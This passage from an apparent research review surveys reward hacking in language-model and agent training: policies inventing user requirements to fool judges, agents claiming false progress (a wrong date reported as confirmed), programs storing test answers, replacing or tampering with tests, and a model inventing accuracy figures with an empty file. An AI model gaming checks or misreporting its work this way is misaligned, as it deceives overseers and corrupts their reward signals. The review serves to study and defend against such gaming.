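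These answers also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated them above answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the small model just above DeepSeek-R1. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn it about the trick, but the warnings did not work. Another policy, trained on comparisons between pairs of answers, learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's, which put the competing answer at a disadvantage.

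The usual sign of gaming is a training score that rises while the reference score falls, but here both rose. The reasoning judges may have shared the reference judge's weaknesses because they had imitated its reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without that imitation produced the usual pattern. But imitation can't explain why GPT-4.1 was fooled, so some of these weaknesses are probably common among language models. The results also depended on the policy, since policies that started from two Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard.

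An agent's equivalent of the praise for the refusal would be a closing statement that it had verified its work and met every requirement. Liu and colleagues didn't test self-assessment separately from the fake rules and end marker, so their results don't show how much of the score came from it.

### Changing the rubric during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy that takes fewer resources and leaves the judge unchanged. At each update, they remove a random 30% or 50% of each prompt's criteria from the reward. All attempts at a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they are still compared fairly. On average, this only rescales the differences in reward, but it adds the most noise when one attempt's lead depends on a single criterion. For example, a tidy bulleted summary stops earning credit for being "well-organized" whenever that criterion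 is removed, whereas an answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its lead.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. They then tested the models on new questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. An over-credited criterion is one that the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects.

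| Questions | Criteria used in each update | Best reference score | Average reference score, updates 400–600 | Over-credited criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | All | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | All | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. By update 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of it. Across model sizes, dropout improved the later average by 0 to 7 points, though each condition was run once. Removing similar criteria together helped further, because a near-duplicate left in the rubric could still reward the same trick. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than using them all.

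Stopping the runs early would have helped more. At its best, the full-rubric science run scored 67.5, ten points above the later average with dropout. The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. A developer can use a stronger judge to grade occasional checkpoints. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the gap between the two was smallest within 100 updates of the panel score's peak.

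### Useful length and length that only earns points

Longer answers aren't necessarily padded, and the four training studies separated useful material from the rest in different ways. Wen and colleagues used questions with known answers, so a more persuasive argument for a wrong option had no value, whatever its length. Mahmoud and colleagues relied on separate ratings without a rubric. Completeness rose, which suggests that some of the added text was informative, but conciseness and relevance fell, so much of it probably wasn't.

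Yang and colleagues had a stronger judge apply the test questions' criteria, so additional text with the required content would have raised the reference score, but the score fell. Answers from late in the full-rubric runs were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions all of them reached the length limit. Some of the fall may also have come from answers that were cut off before they reached the required content.

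Arena-Hard gave Liu and colleagues a partial test of whether length and formatting explained their results, because it can statistically correct for both. Without the correction, the policy trained on pairwise comparisons beat the benchmark's baseline models more than 95% of the time. With it, the policy still scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, so most of its advantage came from the content of its deceptive answers.

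Users often want thorough reports too, and a judge that rewards coverage may be reflecting what they want. Some evidence supports this view. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, the test of health questions, and 76% of the weight in those criteria also rewards including something. The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the stronger judge improved from 0.21 to 0.32 on these criteria.

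The panel's preference for shorter answers also partly reflects its instructions, which told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer and based the scale for factual correctness on the number of false claims rather than the proportion. A model that writes almost three times as much at the same accuracy will therefore lose points. Someone who wants as many possibilities as possible and can check each one might reasonably prefer the trained model.

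However, when the panel judged without a rubric, it still preferred the starting model on 57% of the HealthBench questions without ties, a much narrower margin than on the medical questions from the training collection. The answers also grew less on HealthBench, by a factor of 1.7. The HealthBench rubrics put more weight on faults, but they can't explain the smaller growth, because the model never trained on them.

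Final reports have a narrower purpose than medical answers, since users read them largely to decide whether to accept the work. "I did not check the mobile app" is worth including because it could change that decision. A list of 20 checks is useful if the agent ran them all, but can make a user overconfident if it ran only 15. None of these four studies gave users long and short reports on the same attempts and counted how often they correctly accepted or rejected the work, which would test the objection directly.

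### How judges treat failed agents

A confident report is more likely to earn a reward if the judge has trouble recognizing failure. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model with no special training as a judge, read 43,445 trajectories from a coding agent and decide whether the agent had resolved the issue in each. Unit tests showed that 14,704 of the attempts had failed, and the model recognized only 51 of those failures.

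The model's other verdicts were no more informative. It accepted 85.4% of the failed attempts and the same share of the successful ones, and most of the remaining attempts produced no usable verdict. An agent rewarded by such a judge would learn almost nothing about success, and whatever it did learn would depend largely on which trajectories led the judge to give an unusable reply.

Training improved the judge considerably. Hu and Chong first had it imitate explanations that GPT-5.5 wrote after comparing successful and failed attempts at the same issue. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using the test results as the correct verdicts. The final judge rejected 64% of failed attempts and accepted 85% of successful ones. Some of the failures it accepted may be hard to detect without running the code.

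Judges of computer-use agents show the same leniency, though how much depends heavily on the model and the design. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* compares three judges with human labels on an internal set of 140 attempts and an external set of 106. WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge are older designs, and the researchers built the third, the Universal Verifier. In the last two columns, the first number is for the internal set and the second is for the external set.

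| Judge | Model | What it reads | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | Screenshots and final answer | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | The same | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | Selected screenshots and actions | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | The same | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | Selected screenshots, actions and final answer | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

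When each judge used its original model, the one that read the agent's final answer was more lenient than the one that didn't. The gap nearly disappeared when both used GPT-5.2, so reading the final answer was probably not the main cause. A stronger model made both older judges stricter, but it also made them reject more good work.

The Universal Verifier accepted fewer failed attempts than the older designs using the same model. It writes its rubric before it receives the attempt, because a model that writes and applies criteria in one step tends to fit them to what the agent did. It then scores the attempt twice, once from the agent's actions alone and once with the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. If the screenshots contradict the agent's account, the verifier relies on the screenshots. The researchers developed the verifier on the internal set, so the external set is the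 fairer test.

People can be lenient too. After annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Some had presumably missed the failure in a long record, though others may have deferred to the verifier.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes similar problems in commercial use, where judges of code gave too much credit for clear names, neat structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that would appear only when the code ran. Wahi was using the judges to improve prompts, not to train models, but an agent trained on such a judge would be rewarded for polishing its code's appearance.

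### Rewriting what the agent wrote

*Gaming the Judge (2026)* used 800 trajectories from web agents to test whether an agent's own words influence the judge, which these error rates don't measure. A language model rewrote the reasoning the agent had recorded at each step, while the actions and screenshots stayed the same, so any change in a judge's verdict had to come from the rewritten reasoning. In one case, the agent needed to select March 30 as a check-in date but clicked March 31. The rewritten reasoning stated that it had chosen March 30 and that the system had confirmed the date. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly failed the original attempt but passed the rewritten one.

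The experiment covered nine judges and five kinds of rewriting. Invented progress had the largest effect, adding 20 to 30 percentage points to the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accepted. A more confident style, with no new claims, typically added 5 to 10 points. Making the reasoning appear slow and careful had relatively little effect. Models that interpreted screenshots better, such as o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, were harder to fool. A judge's accuracy on the original trajectories poorly predicted how well it resisted the rewritten ones.

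In a smaller test with live agents, the researchers gave two copies of an agent built on GPT-5 mini different instructions for writing their reasoning. One had to report problems plainly, and the other had to sound confident and play problems down. The two succeeded almost equally often on 50 tasks, but the judges GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points, respectively.

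Neither test involved training an agent, and both changed the reasoning during the task, not the final report. Still, they suggest that such judges would reward a confident tone, and false statements of progress even more. That fits the prediction that detailed invented accounts could replace bare claims of success as training continues.

Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of invented progress from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. For Pixtral-12B, it fell only from 36 to 32 points. Having the judge list the task's key requirements first also helped some models, but less consistently. Judges that became harder to fool often accepted fewer of the attempts that had succeeded.

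## Experiments on loopholes in automatic checks

A confident tone has no effect on a test suite, so to earn a programmatic reward without doing the task, an agent has to exploit something the tests don't cover or change the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found wrong patches that pass the tests for 28.5% of 49 real bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 25% of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a similar collection. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three frontier models, when told to look for exploits in 1,860 command-line tasks, found at least one for 22% of the tasks.

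Models exploit these gaps mainly by fitting their answers to the visible cases, changing the tests, or listing instances instead of finding a rule. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines another method, in which an agent can look up the real fix and copy it because the project's files still contain its later history.

### Answers fitted to the visible cases

In SimHack, Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to write a program for each of about 1,000 problems. In one version, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a program earned full reward if it passed either the complete test suite or just the examples. The models learned to write programs that stored the examples' answers. One program, meant to count the ways to color a grid, returned stored numbers for three grid sizes and zero for every other size.

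Among the programs that passed only the examples, ordinary mistakes were at first much more common than stored answers, but later most of these programs stored the answers. This is probably because a program that stores the answers passes the examples every time, while a mistaken program passes them only by luck.

Agents can also exploit loopholes in data. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a public test score to improve. In one task, each row of data came from a source, such as a device, that appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up that source's past values instead of learning how the measurements relate to the outcome. This raised the public score but didn't help with new sources. On average, two judge models classified 57.1% of runs across all the tasks as gaming.

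The rate was still 54.0% when the instructions warned against shortcuts such as lookups, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Without it, an agent told only to raise the public score might reasonably regard a lookup as fair. The experiment tested models that had already been trained, so the results don't show which reward taught them the habit.

### Changes to the tests

Deng and colleagues' other version of the task let the model replace the tests. The prompt mentioned that run_tests() would evaluate the program, but didn't show the function. If the model wrote its own function with that name, the checker ran it and gave full reward when it passed. The researchers counted an attempt as gaming if the model's tests were harmful, even when its program was correct. Tests were harmful if, for example, they accepted a placeholder that always returned zero. A model can therefore learn to tamper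 with tests while still solving problems, and its success rate won't reveal the tampering.

Models can learn to tamper with tests before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built arithmetic tasks that a model could either solve or pass by altering the test code. Models learned to cheat this way when as little as 1% of the examples they were trained to imitate contained such cheating, and reinforcement learning then made it more common.

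*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b on multi-step coding tasks with exploitable tests. It then gave the model new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheating solution could pass. Earlier training intended to give the model a good character did not prevent gaming.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, on which reinforcement learning produced less gaming than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen3 models don't readily carry exploits from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues also used Qwen3 models, but within each of their setups, every problem had the same loophole. The contrast fits the prediction that exploits spread less easily between problems when the loopholes vary, although the two projects differed in other ways.

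### Predicting when gaming will take over

The starting rate of gaming was a poor guide to when gaming would become dominant, so Deng and colleagues built a simulator that also accounts for the training plan. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an attempt is correct, games the checker, or does neither. At each simulated update, it draws a group of attempts, compares their rewards as GRPO would, and adjusts the probabilities. It also adjusts the probabilities for other problems, since a trick learned on one can carry over to the rest.

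The researchers set the size of these adjustments using ten real training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted when a 4-billion-parameter model would game the check in half its attempts under eight new training plans. The median prediction was off by 11.3%. Estimates based on five real runs of each plan were off by 23.5%, because the timing varies a lot between runs of the same plan.

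Gaming took over sooner when training began with easy problems and when the model made more attempts per problem. The researchers suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for later, and hard problems have few correct solutions to compete with the trick. More attempts give the model more chances to find a rare trick. Four problem orders chosen using the simulator delayed the takeover by 97% on average, compared with four standard orders. The method requires a detector that already recognizes the trick, so it can't identify unknown loopholes.

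### Lists in place of rules

A model can also exploit a checker without changing the tests or storing their answers in a program. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied models that give a single answer to puzzles about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. The model reads a description of several trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and must find a rule that explains the labels.

Suppose train0 has a red car, car0, and travels east, while train1 has a blue car, car1, and travels west. The loose check applies the model's answer to these two trains and accepts it if it labels both correctly. The strict check first renames the trains and cars, so that train0 becomes t1, car0 becomes c1, and so on, but keeps the colors and directions the same. A rule about colors still works after the renaming, but an answer that depends on the old names does not.

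| Answer | Loose check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| A train travels east if it has a red car | Accepts | Accepts |
| train0 travels east and train1 travels west | Accepts | Rejects |
| A train travels east if it includes car0 | Accepts | Rejects |

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B that differed only in which check determined the reward. When the model was trained with the loose check, its scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Its loose score then continued to rise while its strict score leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero when the model was trained with the strict check. This is good evidence that the loose check caused the habit, although it comes from only one run with each check.

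The strict check also misses some bad answers. An answer that lists the exact combination of colors on each eastbound train would still pass after the renaming, even if it was useless for new trains. A gap near zero therefore rules out answers that depend on names, but not every kind of list.

Some finished models have the same habit. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed only the loose check, while GPT-5 gave four. The number for GPT-5 mini rose from zero at low reasoning effort to more than 80 at high effort. Across all models, 40 of these answers came from the easier half of the puzzles and 458 from the harder half. Helff and colleagues found none in models they believe were not trained on programmatic rewards. However, two Olmo 3 models that were trained on such rewards also gave none, so this training doesn't always produce the habit. A version of the larger Olmo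 3 model that was trained for longer gave 13.

### Test suites that are leaky by accident

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of gaps that test writers had left by accident, whereas most of these training experiments used deliberate loopholes. The tasks were short Python exercises from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per exercise. Another project, MBPP+, had generated about 105 extra tests for each. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 exercises. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, another five used the extra tests, and everything else was the same.

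Before the main runs, Zhang registered the main comparison and a threshold for harm. The original tests would count as harmless if they lowered the model's score on new exercises by less than 1.5 percentage points. After 400 updates, the models trained on the extra tests were ahead by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75, so the original tests were harmless by this standard. But both groups had improved by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that improvement.

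The reward was much less accurate. It was 8.37 points higher on the original tests than on the extra ones, without a matching gain on new exercises. Zhang could predict where the errors would occur by sampling 16 answers per exercise from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them. On the exercises that this audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

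These failures stayed at about 15% of rewarded programs throughout training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. In follow-up runs of 800 updates with two other small models, Zhang again found no increase in the failure rate, though the test for one model could have missed a modest rise.

Training compares programs within a group, which helps explain this. A correct program and a wrong one that both pass get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. It favors errors only when every accepted program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with any accepted program. The errors also had little in common. On the exercise with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. Storing the visible answers, by contrast, is one strategy that works on many problems, so each success can reinforce its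 use on others.

The null result may not extend to agents on long tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on long projects. The gap between their scores on visible and held-out tests widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

Zhang could measure the errors only because a second set of tests existed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains why the training record, which contains the prompts, the answers and the checker's verdicts, is not enough. If a wrong answer passes, the record is the same as if the answer were right, so no analysis of the record alone can reveal the error.

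### Related models with different training

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs, training a classifier and speeding up code. Each task could be solved honestly but also offered natural opportunities to cheat. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model. V3's later training relied mainly on imitation, whereas R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. V3 cheated on 0.6% of the standard tasks and R1-Zero on 13.9%.

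| Model | Gaming on standard tasks | Gaming on harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Thaman calls the DeepSeek comparison observational because the two models differed in all their later training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. The comparison also doesn't separate programmatic rewards from judged ones. OpenAI's and Google's models show a similar pattern, with more gaming by those that rely most on reinforcement learning for reasoning. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning and never gamed a standard task, so what else a developer trains for evidently matters a great deal.

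The harder versions offered the same opportunities to cheat but took more work to complete honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model in the table cheated more on them. Hard tasks also led models to exploit judges more in Lyu and colleagues' math experiments.

### When the checker rejects good work

Stricter tests reduce false positives, but they can reject correct programs. When Zhang examined the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, only 48% were clearly wrong. In many of the other cases, the extra tests were flawed. For example, some used invalid inputs or required a different convention.

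Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger disagreement in *Terminal-World*. They had language models write 5,723 command-line tasks with tests, then collected one attempt at each task from an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2. About 60% of the attempts failed the tests. Four judge models read the instructions and trajectories of 300 failed attempts and, by majority vote, rated 67.7% of them complete.

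The tests may well have been wrong in many of these cases. A language model wrote them, and the quality check required only that they run properly and fail before the agent starts work. Nobody had to show that a correct solution would pass, so a test that demanded a file name the task never stated could have been accepted.

There is also good reason to doubt the judges' verdicts, because the judges could not inspect the files the agent left behind and the researchers report no human review of the sample. The four judges largely agreed with one another, but they may all have been too lenient, as Hu and Chong's untrained judge was.

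*Terminal-World* contains an example of what such a judge might miss. An agent had to fix a document's layout by replacing words only with synonyms from a list. It used words not on the list, then reported that all its replacements were allowed.

The judges' verdicts also conflict with the paper's claim that its tasks are nearly as hard as Terminal-Bench 2.0. As evidence for that claim, Cheng and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rates, which are about 40% on their tasks and 38% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But if 67.7% of the failures were really successes, the model completed about 81% of their tasks (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.677). The agent had step-by-step guidance when it produced the training attempts, which makes a high success rate more plausible, but tasks solved that often can hardly be as hard as the paper claims.

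The researchers trained models to imitate about 2,300 attempts, either a mixture of passes and failures or passes alone. At both model sizes tested, the models trained on the mixture solved two more of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Failed attempts evidently contain useful steps, but that would be true even if the tests had correctly failed them. The results therefore don't show how often the tests were wrong and how often the judges were. Someone would have to inspect the final files to find out.

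If a checker rejects good work, training on group comparisons would probably teach the agent to guess what the tests expect and abandon other sound approaches, which narrows its search. Suppose that six of eight attempts complete a task, but only four save the result in the format that the tests expect, while two use another valid format. The checker accepts only those four, and each gets an advantage of +0.935. The other two valid attempts get −0.935, the same as the two real failures.

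Worse, a faulty test may reject every faithful solution and accept only one written to satisfy it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* uses contradictory tasks of this kind to measure gaming. If such tests were included in training by accident, they would reward special-casing and penalize following the instructions. These are inferences, since none of these studies varied how often correct work was failed and measured the habits that resulted.

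### Comparison with persuasion

Agents usually exploit a checker by changing the work itself, whereas they persuade a judge by changing how they describe it. The difference is smaller when the checker reads part of a report. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to train a model and report three measures of its accuracy. The submission check confirmed only that the report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, invented plausible numbers and submitted them with an empty file. A judge might also have required a convincing account of the training.

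If an automatic check doesn't cover the final report, an agent that repairs only the website's login gets the same reward whether it admits skipping the mobile app or claims that every login route is safe. A judge that reads only the report would probably score the false claim higher. If a developer adds such a judge to the tests, the agent could learn to make incomplete repairs that pass the tests and hide the omissions from the judge.

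The same reasoning casts doubt on Helff and colleagues' suggestion that training may have pushed some models to conceal the shortcut in the train puzzles. These models disguised their lists as rules, as in the answer about car0. The loose check gives an open list and a disguised one the same reward, so it doesn't favor the disguise. The models may simply have been following the instruction to write a rule.

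Developers can close many of a checker's loopholes with ordinary engineering. When Thaman restricted access to grading files, verified intermediate steps and tightened the format checks, the average rate of gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Warning a judge about misleading claims had less consistent results in *Gaming the Judge*, and some judges that became harder to fool also rejected more good work.

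## Training studies of self-checking, retries and breadth of search

A judge can reward an agent for checking its work or merely for saying that it did, so researchers have to count actual checks separately from claimed ones to find out whether training made the agent more careful.

### Executed and announced checks

An executed check is a tool call whose result could have shown that the work was wrong. An announced check is a statement in the agent's messages or final report that a check took place. The table applies these definitions to an agent that has just repaired the website's login.

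| What the agent does next | Executed check | Announced check |
|---|---|---|
| Submits an empty password to the mobile app and reports the result | Yes | Yes |
| Does the same but leaves it out of the report | Yes | No |
| Writes "I verified the mobile login" without opening the app | No | Yes |
| Reruns the two website tests when nothing has changed since they passed | No | No |

A researcher can use the trajectory to count both the checks an agent announces and the checks it runs. A language model can list every statement about checking, and code can list the calls that ran tests or inspected results after the last change. Matching the two lists gives the share of announced checks that the agent executed. The researcher can also run each test on the unrepaired program, because a test that passes there too is no evidence that the repair worked. Tests for side effects should pass both before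 and after the repair, so the researcher can plant a fault and see whether the test fails. Retries need a separate count, because an agent that repeats a failed call is trying to do the work, not test it.

A judge may reward both running a check and claiming to have run one, because both appear as text in the trajectory, and a claim such as "I verified the mobile login" is easier to read than pages of tool output. To find out which one a judge rewards, a developer could delete the claim from one copy of a trajectory and the tool call from another, then have the judge score both copies and the original.

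Phrases about checking may become even less informative during training. *RAGEN-2* (2026) describes how an agent's written reasoning can turn into a template that depends less and less on the task.

### Agents that must supply evidence

A developer can also design the reward so that an agent's announcements count for little. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Android app agents to submit evidence with their final message. Each piece of evidence is one action and the screen that followed it. The agent selects evidence by step number, so it can't rewrite the record. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, reads only the task, the message and the selected steps, and is instructed to assume that anything not shown did not happen.

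If the record contains no good evidence, the agent can act further to create some. For example, after clicking the button that installs a browser extension, it can look for the extension's icon in the toolbar. This is an executed check, since the icon might be missing.

The agent earns 0.2 for relevant evidence and another 0.8 if the judge finds, in at least two of three readings, that the evidence proves success. The reward subtracts a small amount for each item of evidence to stop agents from submitting too much. Evidence of failure counts as relevant, so an agent earns 0.2 if it admits a failure and provides evidence of it. But an agent that falsely claims success can earn the same 0.2, plus 0.8 whenever it fools the judge. The reward therefore still favors claiming success, though fooling this judge should be harder.

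With training, all four models took fewer turns and wrote shorter responses, and the number of evidence items settled at about 1.5 per attempt. Llama-3.1-8B, which acted without writing out its reasoning, at first submitted its last few screens and later only the final one. In one example, a Qwen3-8B agent recording an expense submitted separate screens for the amount, the date and the category. Cai and colleagues don't count the actions that agents took only to gather evidence, so such actions may have become more common even as attempts became shorter.

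The penalty on evidence may partly explain why the agents learned to do less. Late in training, the attempts at a task tended to all succeed or all fail. When all eight succeed, they differ mainly in how many items of evidence they submit, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that small difference into large advantages. The agent would then learn mostly to submit less evidence. Training on the same 726 tasks twice may also have contributed.

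Success rates also rose, but much of the gain came from imitation, before reinforcement learning began. Imitation raised Qwen3-8B from 10.1% to 26.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 36.2%. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.3% to 30.2% with imitation, then only to 30.4% with reinforcement learning. The experiment didn't include a reinforcement learning run in which the same judge read ordinary trajectories, so the results can't separate the effect of demanding evidence from the effect of training in general.

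### Judges that vote and judges that investigate

In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate a desktop computer. They gave the judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, screenshots of each attempt but none of the agent's words. They queried the judge four times about each attempt and rewarded the agent only if all four answers were yes. To test this design, they compared the judge's verdicts with human labels and trained an agent on each version of the reward.

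| What the judge reads | Queries | Successful attempts accepted | Accepted attempts that had succeeded | Agent's success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and the agent's responses | One | 74.5% | 44.3% | 24.0% |
| Screenshots | One | 61.7% | 53.7% | 25.6% |
| Screenshots | Four, unanimous | 51.1% | 61.5% | 27.2% |

These figures imply that for every 100 real successes the judge accepted, it also accepted 94 failures when it read the agent's responses, 53 when it saw only screenshots, and 32 with unanimous voting. The judge evidently repeats many of its mistakes, because voting would have removed far more of them if they were independent. A failure with a 50% chance of being accepted once would then be accepted four times in a row only 6% of the time.

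The differences in the agents' success rates are small and come from one group of tasks. They fit the view of Yang and colleagues that accepting failures harms training more than rejecting successes does.

The full benchmark, OSWorld, has 369 tasks, including 30 that are impossible by design, where the agent should report that it cannot proceed. Training raised UI-TARS-7B's success rate on the possible tasks from 11.3% to 15.8%, but its overall rate rose only from 17.7% to 20.2%. The share of impossible tasks it recognized must therefore have fallen, from about 90% to about 70%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge knew too little about the software, or that rewards for failed attempts made the agent overconfident.

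The training tasks also affected how readily the agent gave up. On the smaller group of tasks, an agent trained on some impossible tasks recognized 41.3% of the impossible test tasks, while an agent trained without them recognized 22.1%.

A judge can also gather evidence itself. In *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a language model decides what would prove success and sends a second agent into the app to look for it. If the task was to take two photos, the second agent opens the gallery and checks for two new ones. Such checks are usually easier than the tasks themselves. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, one agent completed 66.7% of the checks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of tasks of the original kind in an average of 14.7 steps.

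The main version of the system reduced false acceptances from 7.7% to 3.4% of all attempts, while false rejections stayed at 3.4%. As a share of failed attempts, false acceptances fell from about 16% to 7%. A cruder version that did not carefully plan what to inspect accepted even fewer failures, but it rejected more than twice as many successes as the judge without inspections.

Dai and colleagues used these verdicts to decide when an agent should start a task again, which raised the success rate of one agent, V-Droid, from 56.5% to 67.2%. The surrounding procedure triggered the retries, and no agent was trained on the verdicts, so the experiment shows no learned change in behavior. In training, such a judge would probably reward an agent's own checks only when they improve the result, much as a test suite does. *SmartSnap*, in contrast, can reward a check that merely confirms a success,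 because the agent needs the evidence.

### First-try success and success in many tries

Training can separately change how broadly an agent searches within one attempt and across attempts. Extra attempts can't always replace extra steps within an attempt. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent that doesn't know who directed the film must first search for the director's name and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, even a hundred attempts won't help much.

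Researchers usually assess variety across attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training eliminates an approach that only some tasks need, pass@k can fall even as pass@1, the first-try success rate, rises.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared single-answer models trained on programmatic rewards for math, code and visual problems with their starting models. The trained models did better with a few tries, but the starting models did better with tens or hundreds. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell steadily. Yue and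 colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

Researchers have since disputed why this narrowing happens and whether it is inevitable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 100%. Even if the true rate were only 1%, pass@256 would be 92%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's answers on fewer solutions.

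Their math experiments support this account. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs of training, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt fails, so they used an update that makes every failed answer less probable.

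*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers an explanation of how training on solved problems harms performance on others. It reports that the loss of variety in answers to solved questions spreads to unsolved ones.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training may narrow the set of solvable problems and that prolonged training can widen it. The later passes in Chen and colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect. However, those passes repeated the same roughly 7,500 problems, and new problems might have led to a different result.

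Training can also enable a model to solve problems that it never solved in many tries before training. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a vision-language model solved none of the harder mazes in 512 tries before training, but solved about 10% of mazes with two turns afterward. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that training makes a model more reliable on problems it already solves and may produce new behavior on problems near the limit of its ability.

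### Variety in the attempts of search agents

These studies concern single answers, whereas Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested an agent that searches a small collection of texts. They varied the number of attempts and the number of search rounds per attempt. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they trained one agent with GRPO, using a programmatic reward for matching the expected answer. They trained another to imitate correct search records for the same 200 questions.

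The table shows results on 100 questions that, like the one about the film director, require two linked searches.

| Agent | Solved on the first try | Solved at least once in 64 tries | Different search sequences in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.3% | 77 | 40.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 81 | 45.5 |
| Imitation | – | 73 | 14.7 |

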